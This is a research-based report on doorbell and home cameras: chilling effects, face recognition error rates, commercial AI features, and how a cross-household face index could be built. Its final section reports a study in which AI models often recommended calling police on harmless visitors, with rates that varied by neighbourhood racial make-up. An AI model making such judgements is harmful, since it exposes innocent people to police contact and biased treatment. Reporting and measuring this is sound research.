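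The surveillance reminder cut the response rate on sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The effect was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who didn't, perhaps because better-informed people know which opinions are dangerous to express. The promise of encryption made no detectable difference. If people respond to home cameras in the same way, a company's privacy assurances may do little to reverse self-censorship that has already begun.

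Effects in a democracy look smaller and less certain. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic, and a random 70 percent of prompts also mentioned the tracking of people's data in both. Compared with the other prompts, those that mentioned tracking lowered participants' comfort with sharing an opinion online by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. They also reduced the odds of searching for information on the topic by 13 percent and the odds of answering a personal question by 23 percent.

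These effects come from comparing each person's responses at different moments. People who happened to receive more surveillance prompts overall were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. The prompts raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 of a point, about a quarter of the fall in their comfort with sharing opinions, so something else in the articles may have put people off. In one pair of articles, the control version covered abortion bans in US states, while the surveillance version described women deleting their period-tracking apps because of the bans, which gave readers an example of self-protection to follow.

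Surveys that simply ask people about their behaviour produce much larger numbers. Festic and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users in which between 20 and 45 percent reported holding back in one online activity or another. The gap is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks people if doorbell cameras have changed their habits.

### Activists and unrest in authoritarian states

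Activists describe more serious consequences in interviews. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, found that surveillance interfered with free expression and assembly in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Stevens, Fussey and Murray (2023), in *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, describe a range of such effects in Zimbabwe. For *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), researchers interviewed Ugandans who had protested against an oil pipeline, all of whom assumed that the state was watching them closely. One had changed phones three times after hearing strange noises on the line. Such noises are weak evidence of a tapped phone, but the case shows how belief in surveillance can alter behaviour by itself.

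These protesters had kept protesting, though. Interviews with activists miss anyone who was frightened off before becoming one, so they probably understate how many people surveillance deters. The interviews also show that people adapt. American students have also worn masks and keffiyehs at campus demonstrations to hide from cameras, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes protests*.

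The largest datasets come from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local unrest led authorities to buy more face recognition technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

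*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, examines cameras and face recognition software separately. The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images, much as Sheng's team did in 16 cities, and linked them to the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. There were fewer protests within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, and some signs that protesters had moved 200 to 400 metres away. Cities that had bought face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense.

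The researchers argue that cameras make people nearby restrain themselves, while face recognition lets police find organisers and stop a protest before it grows. Only the first is a chilling effect. If they are right, police intervention caused much of the fall in Chinese unrest, and people's own caution caused a smaller, more local part.

### How far these findings apply to a doorbell

None of the stronger studies involved a neighbour's camera, and the situations differ in ways that affect how people might react.

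| Setting | Who may be watching | What people notice | What they might fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery to a home with a doorbell | The customer | The camera at the door | A complaint, public shaming, a police report |
| Walking past a neighbour's doorbell | The neighbour, and police if they obtain the clip | The camera, if they look | Gossip, a post on Neighbors, a mistaken accusation |
| Reading Wikipedia in 2013 | The NSA | News reports, with nothing on the screen | Suspicion of terrorism |
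| Answering a survey in Kazakhstan | The government | A written reminder | Arrest or harassment |
| Protesting in a Chinese city | The police | Street cameras | Detention |

The largest difference is the penalty. Effects measured in Kazakhstan or China are probably too high for most people in American suburbs, who have little reason to fear prison for walking down the street. They may be closer for undocumented immigrants, who could be deported if a clip reached the wrong person. Penalties can also rise without any change to the cameras. According to Undark, at least eight US states made package theft a felony in the five years to late 2023, so a false accusation like the one against Chrisanna Elser can have more serious consequences.

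Cameras are also harder to avoid than Wikipedia articles, which makes people less likely to change their behaviour. A reader can skip an article and lose almost nothing, but a person who avoids a friend's street loses the visit. People who live opposite a camera can't avoid it without moving. However, cameras' visibility makes people more likely to change their behaviour, because they see door cameras every day, while they learned of the NSA's surveillance only through the news.

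Some AI functions would make a doorbell more like a state surveillance system. Face recognition would matter most, because owners could identify passers-by they don't know. Searching many households' video for one person would let somebody reconstruct a whole walk instead of a moment at one gate. Automatic alerts would remove the protection people now have because nobody watches most of the footage. Karpa notes in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that ICE agents already scan faces in the field with an app. If agencies could run doorbell clips through such software, a passer-by's fears would be closer to those of a protester in a Chinese city.

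The Chinese findings support this ranking, since identification changed behaviour there, while cameras alone had little effect across a city. But passers-by can't see a search that runs on a company's servers, so any chilling effect would depend on their hearing about it, as Ring's customers did during the Super Bowl.

### People who feel safer or get used to cameras

Cameras also reassure people, including some of those they record. Nguyen found that drivers liked seeing a camera because it could support their account if a customer accused them of theft or attacked them. Drury, who was very uneasy about Search Party, had always kept security cameras at home after surviving a kidnapping as a teenager. In Akron, residents took all but six of the free doorbells within about four months, despite having to share footage with police, and the city cited high demand when it considered expanding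 the scheme. People who feel safer might go out more, the reverse of a chilling effect, but researchers haven't measured that either.

Continued purchases show that owners think the cameras' benefits to them outweigh the drawbacks to them. That judgement doesn't include the drawbacks for neighbours, so we can infer little about bystanders from it.

Some evidence suggests that people get used to surveillance. In the Swiss experiment, participants' comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 of a point over the 19 prompts, more than each surveillance prompt lowered it. But they may have grown used to the study rather than to surveillance, and their comfort with giving out personal information fell over the same weeks. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which about 71 percent believed that the government was monitoring Muslims' internet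 activity, but about 89 percent had not changed their own use. Surveillance can also provoke people. Festic and colleagues summarise a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, in which opponents of the government feared the new national security law more but were also more politically active.

People can get used to cameras and still be affected by them. Someone who stopped cutting past a house three years ago because of its camera may no longer think about why.

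### The study that nobody has run

No published study appears to have measured whether people protest, canvass or visit less near home cameras. Los Angeles police sought protest-related footage from Ring owners in 2020, so protesters' worries have some basis, but there is no count of people who stayed away as a result. In Maynooth University's *The rise of the all-seeing smart doorbell in our towns & cities*, a researcher who once went door to door in an Irish suburb makes an informed guess that similar fieldwork would be much harder today. That could be because residents can now ignore a stranger from the sofa, even if strangers are just as willing to knock.

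A city that gives away doorbells could run the visiting study cheaply. Akron had about 6,800 eligible residents, far more than it had doorbells. It could have given doorbells to a randomly chosen half of the streets, choosing by street rather than by house because a camera on one house also films the path next door. Infrared counters at the gates, which record that somebody passed but not who, would measure visits on both sets of streets before and after installation. Volunteers for a charity or a political campaign could then canvass randomly assigned lists of houses, while their phones logged the ones they skipped. Since few doorbells show up in Street View images, somebody would have to walk the streets and record existing cameras.

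For protests, researchers could randomise information instead of cameras. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) did something similar for a climate rally on September 20, 2019. It asked people beforehand whether they intended to go, gave some of them new information, and asked afterwards whether they had gone. A version for home cameras would need a group planning a lawful march through residential streets. Everyone who signed up would get a reminder, and for a random half it would include one extra true sentence, saying that homes on the route have cameras and that police can ask the owners for footage. If each version came with a flyer of a different colour, stewards could count the colours at the march without recording anyone's name.

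If 30 percent of those who signed up normally came, detecting a fall of 3.3 points, the size of Karpa's effect in Kazakhstan, would take about 2,900 people in each group. Detecting a fall of 10 points would take about 290 per group. Both figures assume 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm risk, as in the burglary calculations. The organisers would have to accept that the extra sentence might keep some of their supporters away.

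## Tests of face recognition at the front door

Face recognition lets a home camera attach a name to someone it records. Its reach beyond one household depends on how often the software identifies people correctly in doorbell video and how many stored faces it can search at once.

### From a face to a name

Patrick Grother works on face recognition testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. His June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), covers the steps most systems follow.

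1. Detection: the software finds a face in the frame.
2. Alignment: it turns and resizes the face so that features such as the eyes sit in standard positions.
3. Faceprint: a neural network computes a faceprint from the aligned face. Training teaches it to produce similar numbers for two photos of one person and different numbers for two people.
4. Comparison: the software compares the new faceprint with a stored one and calculates a similarity score.
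5. Threshold: if the score reaches a level that the system's operator has chosen, the software reports a match.

NIST warns that the score is not a probability, so a high score does not mean "90 percent likely to be Chris". Operators learn how far to trust a score by running many pairs of photos through the software and counting two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches. The miss rate is the share of genuine matches that it fails to report.

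*NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) illustrates the trade-off between false matches and missed ones with an invented example. A camera films Marcia, whose face is in the gallery, but the software loses track of her twice and so searches the gallery three times. In two of the searches the closest face is Mary's, with scores of 3.142 and 2.901. In the third it is Marcia's, with a score of 4.498. With a threshold of 4, the system names only Marcia. With a threshold of 3 it also names Mary, and with a threshold of 5 it names no one.

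A phone that unlocks by face recognition makes a single comparison to check that the user is its owner. A doorbell runs a search, which compares the new face with everyone in a gallery. Each extra person in the gallery adds another chance of a false match, though a doorbell's gallery is very small.

### What Ring and Google sell

Ring's Familiar Faces is off by default and needs a paid plan. According to Ring's *Familiar Faces*, once the feature is on, the camera adds anyone whose face it sees clearly at close range to the account's library as a "New Face". If the owner names the face, the app sends alerts such as "Chris at Front Door". The owner can also filter recordings to see every saved visit by one person. A library holds at most 50 profiles, and only the account owner can manage it. Ring does not offer the feature in a few places with strict laws on face data, and it does not work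 with end-to-end encryption.

Amazon told the EFF in answers to written questions that the recognition runs on Amazon's servers rather than in the camera, and that it does not use the face data to train its software. In its November 2025 letter to Senator Markey, Ring made an exception to this for people who had agreed to take part in trials.

Ring has given two answers about how long it keeps a stranger's face. It told Markey that the feature removes unnamed faces after 30 days. Amazon told the EFF that faces are kept for the customer's video storage period, which it gave as 30 to 180 days, if the camera does not see the person again. The current help page also gives 30 days, counted from the last time the camera recognised the face. Each visit therefore restarts the count, so a courier who comes once a week could stay in the library indefinitely without anyone naming them.

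Ring can keep named faces even longer. It told Markey that it keeps them until the owner deletes them. The help page now adds that Ring deletes the whole library if the owner's cameras recognise nobody for 180 days. A former partner whom the owner once named would therefore stay on file as long as the cameras kept recognising someone else, such as the postman.

At launch, Ring promised in *Introducing Familiar Faces* that face data is "never shared with anyone else". Its letter to Markey ruled out only one kind of sharing, through the police side of Neighbors.

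The feature is spreading to older cameras. Amazon told the EFF that the feature would work on Ring's 2K and 4K devices, but Ring's list now includes 13 lower-resolution 1080p models. Some owners can therefore add face recognition to a doorbell they bought before the feature existed. Amazon's other camera brand, Blink, is testing a near copy called Known Faces in the United States, Canada and Britain. It runs on cameras as low as 720p and can recognise up to five people in one clip, according to Blink's *AI Feature*.

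Google sells a similar feature for Nest cameras through its Home Premium subscription. According to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, all the Nest cameras in a home share one face library, which every adult in the household can edit. The page suggests that owners can label a face with a description such as "mail carrier". Newer Nest cameras keep the face data in internal memory, while older ones, and the onn cameras that Walmart sells for use with Google's app, keep it in the cloud.

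| Camera | Where the face data is | Gallery | Range the company gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 2K and 4K | Amazon's servers | 50 profiles per account | 9 to 13 feet (3 to 4 m) |
| Ring, 1080p | Amazon's servers | 50 profiles per account | About 6 feet (2 m) |
| Blink | Amazon's servers | 50 profiles, named and unnamed together | Best within 1.5 to 10 feet (0.5 to 3 m) |
| Newer Nest | The camera's memory | One library per home | Not given |
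| Older Nest | The cloud | One library per home | Not given |

In June 2026 Google announced that its cameras would also recognise people by their clothing. Android Authority reports that subscribers to the more expensive Advanced plan would get this feature, which uses clothing and other signals when a face is not visible. Google's help page lists body size and clothing colour among those signals. Google also said it would update each person's library with recent pictures. The changes address a real complaint. A 9to5Google writer who uses Nest cameras every day said the existing feature "just doesn't work very well".

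Clothing colour and body size are weak clues to identity, because many people share them and clothes change daily, but they may be enough to tell which member of a household has just walked past with their back to the camera. A mask therefore no longer guarantees anonymity on a camera already set up to recognise the wearer. A red coat and a tall build could also help someone follow a stranger across several cameras in one afternoon without a faceprint, although Google's feature works only within one home. NIST's video test did not cover clothing, so it does not measure how often this kind of recognition goes wrong.

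### How errors grow with the gallery

Suppose a gallery holds N faces and the system wrongly matches any two different people with probability f. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that a stranger's face matches at least one of them:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N × f

The approximation is accurate when N × f is well below 1. For larger galleries, N × f is still the average number of false matches per search. The table uses an illustrative false match rate of one in a million, and its middle row is Grother's example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats.

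| Gallery | False matches per face searched | Rate needed for one false match in 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Household library, 50 faces | 0.00005 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Casino list, 500 faces | 0.0005 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Large database, 10 million faces | 10 | 1 in 1 billion |

At this rate, a doorbell that saw 20 unfamiliar faces a day would give one of them a wrong name about once every 1,000 days. The same software searching 10 million faces would return an average of ten wrong people for every photo of a stranger.

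The last column shows why an operator with a large gallery usually raises the threshold. A higher threshold misses more genuine matches, mainly when the pictures are poor. Two clear portraits of one person score far above almost any threshold, but a half-turned face in shadow may barely pass a low one. Even with border photos, which are much better than most doorbell stills, an algorithm in the middle of NIST's rankings missed 1.08 percent of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A household gallery is so small that Ring could set a low threshold and still make few mistakes.

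The formula has two weaknesses. Some search algorithms adjust their scores so that false matches stay roughly constant as the gallery grows, and their error rates have to be measured in a real test. The formula also treats the people in a gallery as unrelated, while a household library includes many relatives. Apple warns that its Face ID is more likely to confuse twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13, according to Grother, and about 3 percent of American babies are twins or other multiples. A camera would probably mix up two brothers at a rate far higher than 0.00005.

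### What NIST has measured

Face recognition has improved greatly in a decade. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One 2014 algorithm gave them a similarity score that 48 percent of pairs of photos of different people would equal or exceed. A 2024 algorithm gave them a score that fewer than one in two million such pairs would reach.

Face recognition now works well on good photographs, even in very large searches. In 2023 the best algorithm, from Idemia, correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces against a gallery of 12 million police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that its algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches and made more than 40 percent fewer errors on visa and border photos than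 its 2025 entry.

Error rates still differ a great deal between groups. In the tests that Grother summarises, most algorithms had higher false match rates for women, for people born in East Asia and Africa, and for the very young and the old. Grother reports results for a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics, with its threshold set for a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. It wrongly matched about one pair of faces in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

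Differences like these can persist even in a tiny gallery. Suppose a retired Nigerian woman has saved the faces of ten friends of her own age and background. With that algorithm and threshold, another woman like them would have a 13 percent chance of being mistaken for one of the ten (1 − (71/72)¹⁰ ≈ 0.13). If a young Polish man saved the faces of ten similar friends, the chance for another man like them would be about 1 in 1,600. A stricter threshold would lower both chances, and nobody outside Amazon knows whether Ring's software behaves like this.

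Better cameras would not remove the gap in false match rates between demographic groups, because NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures those rates on high-quality frontal portraits. According to the report, differences can arise when a group is scarce in the images used to train an algorithm, so developers can narrow them. Grother points to Chinese algorithms with low false match rates on Chinese faces, and Idemia reports that its 2026 entry was in the top tier for fairness on false matches.

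### Distance, angle and darkness

Doorbell pictures are very different from mugshots. The closest thing to a public test of how well face recognition handles them is NIST's video evaluation, in which people move about without posing. Eleven developers submitted 31 algorithms in 2024, and Hom and colleagues compared the best results with those from 2015.

| Setting | Faces in gallery | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 | False matches allowed |
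|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% | 1 in 18 minutes of video |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% | 1 in 48 minutes |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% | 10 in 10 hours |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% | 200 in 133 hours |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% | 10 in 48 hours |
| News footage | 935 | 62% | 20% | 100 in 12 hours |

These galleries are up to a thousand times larger than Ring's, and the best software still found nearly everyone in most settings. One reason is that a video contains many frames, so the software can use the ones that show the face well. A doorbell has the same advantage when a visitor walks up to the door. But several of the tests filmed only 50 to 80 people, and the table shows only the best algorithm in each setting. News footage was hardest because people often faced away from the camera and the gallery pictures were no better.

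Face recognition gets harder with distance because faces shrink quickly in a wide-angle picture. A 1080p image is 1,920 pixels wide, so a camera with a 140-degree view, like those in the Oxfordshire case, captures about 14 pixels per degree. At 2 metres, the range Ring gives for 1080p cameras, a face 15 centimetres across would cover about 59 pixels. At 9 metres (30 feet), roughly the distance at which a Ring doorbell can start recording, it would cover only about 13. A doorbell therefore records many people who are too far away for it to recognise. Even Ring's sharper cameras recognise faces only out to 13 feet, which covers less than a fifth of the area within 30 feet.

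Software that tries to match a very small face can return the wrong person. Grother shows that an image of 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score against a different person's photo. Turning the head to one side also raises both the miss rate and the false match rate. Ring's short range is therefore a sensible restriction, but it applies only to Familiar Faces. Anyone who takes a still from the clip can submit a 13-pixel face to other software.

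As a visitor approaches a doorbell camera, their face covers more pixels, but the camera sees it from a steeper angle. Ring recommends mounting a doorbell 4 feet (1.2 metres) above the ground. If a visitor's eyes are 5 feet 4 inches from the ground, the camera would look up at them at an angle of about 8 degrees from 10 feet away and about 24 degrees from 3 feet away. Grother's conditions for a good portrait allow the head to tilt 5 degrees up or down, but recent algorithms tolerate much more. He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people, then searched for it with later photos. In 2026, algorithms ranked him first from a photo in full profile and another with his head tilted 55 degrees, though searches with a few of his photos still failed.

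There are no comparable public figures for doorbells at night. Ring recommends daylight and warns that low light reduces performance, while Blink says daylight and infrared night mode both give the best results. The outdoor scenes in NIST's video test included strong light from one direction (NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, 2024), which is common on a porch but is a different problem from darkness. NIST also finds that underexposure makes software miss more dark-skinned people, and that a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people can cause more misses. Both problems are likely with a doorbell, which is fixed at one height and depends on whatever light the porch has.

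Ring could fill these gaps from its own records. It told Markey that it tests accuracy across gender, ethnicity, age and appearance, but does not publish detailed results or specific performance figures. Neither Amazon nor Google was among the 11 developers in NIST's video test. Ring warns owners that misidentification can occur and suggests keeping alerts on for everyone so they don't miss an important event. Outsiders cannot check how serious the problem is unless Ring publishes its false match rate and its miss rates by distance and lighting.

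### Separate galleries or one index

Each Ring account has its own gallery of faces, which limits what Familiar Faces can do but does not protect people from the account's owner. With this feature, the Oxfordshire neighbour could have named one of Mary Fairhurst's regular visitors and called up every recorded visit with a few taps.

An index across all cameras would hold a faceprint for each sighting at every household, with the time and place, so that one search could return a person's movements through a town. The EFF asked Amazon whether it could identify every camera that had detected a given face if police compelled it to, and whether it had discussed this with law enforcement. Amazon answered both questions with one word, "No". That answer described the system at the time, and Amazon did not promise never to build such an index.

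Building one would mean changing several things:

- Ring would have to run face recognition on many more cameras, including those whose owners had never switched it on.
- It would need to keep a dated record of each sighting, instead of a library of 50 people that drops unnamed faces after a month.
- The faceprints would have to come from the same model, because lists of numbers from different models are not comparable. Ring probably meets this condition in large part already, since it computes them on its own servers.
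- A search would have to cross from one account to another. Amazon says it isolates its databases, but engineers would not need to merge them. They could send one face to every household's gallery and collect the answers, much as Search Party looks for one dog across many homes.

None of this requires new hardware. Newer Nest cameras are better protected because they store face data on the device, so Google would first have to send out software that uploaded that data or made each camera run the search itself.

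Errors would limit a national index much more than a local one. Suppose each doorbell's gallery held 20 faces and the system made one false match per million comparisons. A search of a million doorbells would compare 20 million faces and return about 20 wrong people. A search of 500 doorbells around a crime scene would compare 10,000 faces and return a wrong person about once in 100 searches. Police usually know where a crime happened, so errors would do little to protect the people who live nearby.

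Watching for wanted people in real time would produce many more false alerts. If a million doorbells each recorded 20 faces a day and checked them against a list of 500 suspects, the same error rate would produce 10,000 false alerts daily. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after finding that the system in its shops had generated thousands of false matches.

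Bystanders cannot remove their faces from all the separate galleries with a single request. Markey's office said delivery drivers might have to ask at "hundreds or thousands of homes", according to Smalley's *Lawmaker calls facial recognition on doorbell cameras a 'privacy nightmare'*.

### Police searches of a doorbell still

Police do not need Familiar Faces to identify someone on a home camera. Once an owner has shared a clip, an officer can run a still from it through the department's own face recognition software or a commercial service such as Clearview AI. Ring's 50-profile limit, short range and deletion dates do not affect that search, which may compare the face with photos of millions of people.

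Many police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, eight in Grother's example, for a person to review. If the man on the porch is not in the gallery, the list still contains eight people, so Grother puts the false alarm rate in that case at 100 percent. Where software applies a threshold, an investigator may be able to lower it. In Grother's illustration of Clearview AI's approach, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and an optional second search at 42 returns two leads.

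The result then depends on the human reviewer, and people are poor at comparing photos of strangers, though much better with faces they know well. A doorbell owner who gets a false alert for "Chris" can see at once that the visitor is someone else, but a detective looking at a still of a stranger doesn't know the face. The software has also already picked out the people who look most like the suspect, so the detective's impression that one of them resembles the suspect adds little evidence.

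Other evidence can mislead in the same way. If a search of 10 million faces returns ten lookalikes and the detective picks the one who lives closest to the crime, that person's address can't also count as separate confirmation, because it is part of how police chose them. An alibi or a fingerprint would still be independent evidence. Something similar happened to Chrisanna Elser, whose truck was on a list of cars near a theft. In a face search, the suspect would also resemble the person in the video, which would make the accusation look stronger.

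Police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face recognition software linked each man to a photo of someone else. Neither photo came from a home camera, but the same software can search with a still from any source, and a small, dim or tilted face in a porch image makes a false match more likely. Ring's auditors could not obtain counts of such searches, so the number of people misidentified this way is unknown.

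## Tests of models that describe and search video

Face recognition needs a usable view of a face, which doorbell cameras often don't capture. Video-language models also use the rest of the picture, including clothes, vehicles, objects and actions, and describe it in searchable text. They began reaching home cameras in 2024. Searching many households' video used to require people to watch it, but these models make it practical to search it all with one query.

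### From motion alerts to sentences

Early home cameras sent the same alert for any movement, whether it came from a burglar, a cat or a swaying branch. Later cameras used object detectors, which engineers train on a fixed list of labels such as person, car and dog, so the camera can report a person and ignore a branch. But an owner can't use a detector to find anything that isn't on its list, such as a person carrying a ladder.

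A video-language model has no fixed list. According to Google's developer documentation, its Gemini models first take frames from the video, one per second by default. They then convert each frame into tokens, the units a language model processes. Most other models work in broadly the same way. A token of text is a word or part of a word, while a token of video is a list of numbers representing part of a frame. Gemini uses 66 tokens for a frame at low resolution and 258 at high resolution, plus 32 for each second of sound. With time stamps, that comes to about 100 tokens per second of video at the default setting and 300 at high resolution. A 20-second doorbell clip is therefore about 2,000 tokens at the default setting, about as many as 1,500 words of English text.

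The model processes these tokens together with an instruction, such as a request to describe what is happening. It writes the description one token at a time, choosing a likely continuation given the video and the words so far, so its mistakes read as smoothly as its correct answers. If the object in a courier's hand is blurred, the description may call it a phone or a parcel because people at front doors usually hold one or the other.

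Sampling video at one frame per second can also miss detail in fast action, Google warns. If 66 tokens cover each frame evenly, a distant person who fills 1 percent of the picture gets less than one token.

Typed search usually works differently. Engineers train one neural network on pictures and another on their captions, so that each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves a picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The system can then compare any phrase with any picture:

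similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u is the picture's embedding and v is the phrase's. The top line multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their magnitudes. A score near 1 means the picture and phrase match closely, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

The company can compute a clip's embeddings once, when the clip arrives. Each search then embeds the typed phrase and ranks the stored clips against it, without processing any video again. Unless the company sets a minimum score, a search will return clips even when none match.

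GeekWire, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that Ring's search uses a vision-language model to match text to images and is not trained on specific search terms, so owners can try any phrase. One demonstration query was "pizza delivery with red shirt".

### What Ring, Google and Apple sell

Ring's Video Descriptions feature adds a sentence to the alert on the owner's phone, such as "Two people are peering into a white car in the driveway" (Amazon, 2025). The software describes only the main subject that caused the alert and what that subject is doing. Android Authority (2025) reported that the feature launched in June 2025 as a test for some subscribers in the United States and Canada, and by August 2026 Amazon had extended it to other regions. Alexa speakers can also read the description aloud when someone rings the bell, according to Amazon's *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+*.

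Alongside the launch, Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, announced that the company also plans alerts that learn a household's routines and notify the owner only when something is out of the ordinary.

Video Search lets owners search their own recordings by typing a description of up to 200 characters, such as "red truck in my backyard". According to Ring's *Getting started with Video Search*, it covers only motion-triggered clips, even on cameras that record around the clock.

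Google offers similar features for Nest cameras through its Gemini models, including written descriptions and answers to typed questions about a home's recorded video. According to Prospero (2026), in *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google*, Apple added descriptive alerts in June 2026 for cameras that store video in iCloud, matching Ring and Google at a lower price.

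Search Party is different because one request covers many households. According to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, someone reports a lost dog in the Ring app and starts a search. Software then checks recordings from nearby outdoor Ring cameras for a matching dog. If it finds a possible match, the camera's owner gets an alert with a picture of the missing dog and the footage from their camera, and can share the clip or ignore the alert.

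*Ring will help you find a lost dog* in Tom's Guide reports that people can start a search for a lost dog without a subscription or a camera. The search ends after a few hours unless the owner confirms they are still looking.

Fire Watch, a second part of Search Party, looks for wildfires. When Watch Duty, a non-profit that tracks wildfires, reports one nearby, subscribers' outdoor cameras start checking for flames and smoke. Owners can also choose to send Watch Duty regular still images, which it may add to a public map. Sharing stops after 24 hours unless the owner extends it.

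Both parts are on by default. Consumer Reports notes that a new report sets off a scan of every available Ring camera in the neighbourhood without asking owners each time. Owners can switch off either part for all their cameras or for individual ones. Those who keep the default settings can still decide whether to share a match.

| Product | What it looks for | Whose video it covers | Who sees the result first |
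|---|---|---|---|
| Ring Video Descriptions | Whatever caused the alert | One account | The owner |
| Ring Video Search | Whatever the owner types | One account | The owner |
| Gemini features for Nest | Events, or whatever the household asks | One home | The household |
| Apple's descriptive alerts | Whatever caused the alert | One home | The household |
| Search Party for dogs | One lost dog | Outdoor Ring cameras nearby | Each camera's owner |
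| Fire Watch | Flames and smoke | Subscribers' outdoor Ring cameras near a reported fire | Each camera's owner |

### What owners gain

Descriptions probably save owners a lot of worry. An alert that a person is at the door could mean a burglar or a postman, and the owner has to open the app to find out. If the alert describes a courier leaving a box, the owner doesn't need to check. Search saves even more time, because few people will watch a week of clips to find out when a bicycle disappeared.

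Search can also protect privacy. An owner who receives a police request can search for "blue sedan" and send one relevant clip instead of a whole afternoon of footage of the neighbours. This benefit depends on the owner running the search and checking the result.

There is less evidence for Search Party. Ring's *How Search Party for Dogs Is Reuniting Pets with Their Owners* (2026) reports that the feature had helped bring home more than one dog a day since its launch, and that more than 10 million dogs go missing in the United States each year, or over 27,000 a day. The post gives three stories as examples of the feature's impact. In each one, a neighbour reported a sighting after the owner had posted on Neighbors, and none mentions an AI match. The feature may well find more dogs as more people use it.

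Fire Watch could matter far more, because a few minutes' warning of a wildfire can save lives. Ring gives no figures for how often Fire Watch has spotted a fire first, and warns that it can miss real fires and report false ones.

### Whether to call the police

A model's description of a video can lead to a judgement. The most detailed test of such judgements on home camera video is *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, in which Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave 928 Ring clips to three models then among the best available: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. All three are now several generations old, so the results are historical, but the method is still useful.

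The clips came from the Neighbors posts that Dan Calacci had collected for his earlier study. The researchers chose clips from 2019 that were under a minute long, showed one person, and came from the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas. Paid annotators labelled what happened in each. In 39 percent of the clips they saw a theft or a break-in. In the rest, someone waited at the door, left quickly or spoke to a resident.

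Each model received up to ten frames per clip and was told that the video showed an unfamiliar person near someone's home. The researchers then asked if a crime was happening and, in a separate prompt, if the police should be called. They asked each model each question three times per clip, which produced 2,784 responses per question.

| Share of responses that were "yes" | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
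|---|---|---|---|
| Is a crime happening? | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Should the police be called? | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Police, clips with no crime | 12% | 39% | 43% |
| Police, clips with a crime, mostly white areas | 35% | 65% | 48% |
| Police, clips with a crime, other areas | 42% | 52% | 45% |

The GPT-4 figures leave out its refusals, which made up 81 percent of its responses to the police question. Its results are therefore based on far fewer clips than the other models' results.

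All three models recommended calling the police much more often than they reported a crime, a pattern Jain and colleagues call norm inconsistency. The two answers can be compatible, since a person might sensibly call the police about someone trying car doors before anything is stolen. But the models often recommended calling the police for clips in which annotators had seen nothing worse than someone waiting at a door, and Claude did so almost as often as for real crimes.

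The researchers used linear regression to estimate how much each feature of a clip changed the chance of a "yes" when the others stayed the same. Darkness raised the chance by 33 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model, which was more than a theft did for any of them. For Gemini, a visitor leaving quickly had at least as large an effect as a theft. Together, the features explained between 10 and 37 percent of the variation in answers, so most of it came from something the researchers had not measured. The models also often disagreed. GPT-4 and Claude gave different types of answer for 77 percent of clips.

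No model was more likely to recommend calling the police when the subject had darker skin. The neighbourhood's racial make-up did seem to matter, though the prompts gave no location. After adjustment for the activity, time of day, income, house prices and other features, GPT-4 recommended calling the police about 13 percentage points less often in neighbourhoods that were 70 percent white than in those that were 30 percent white. The difference was about 6 points for Gemini and about 4 for Claude, though Claude's was not statistically significant.

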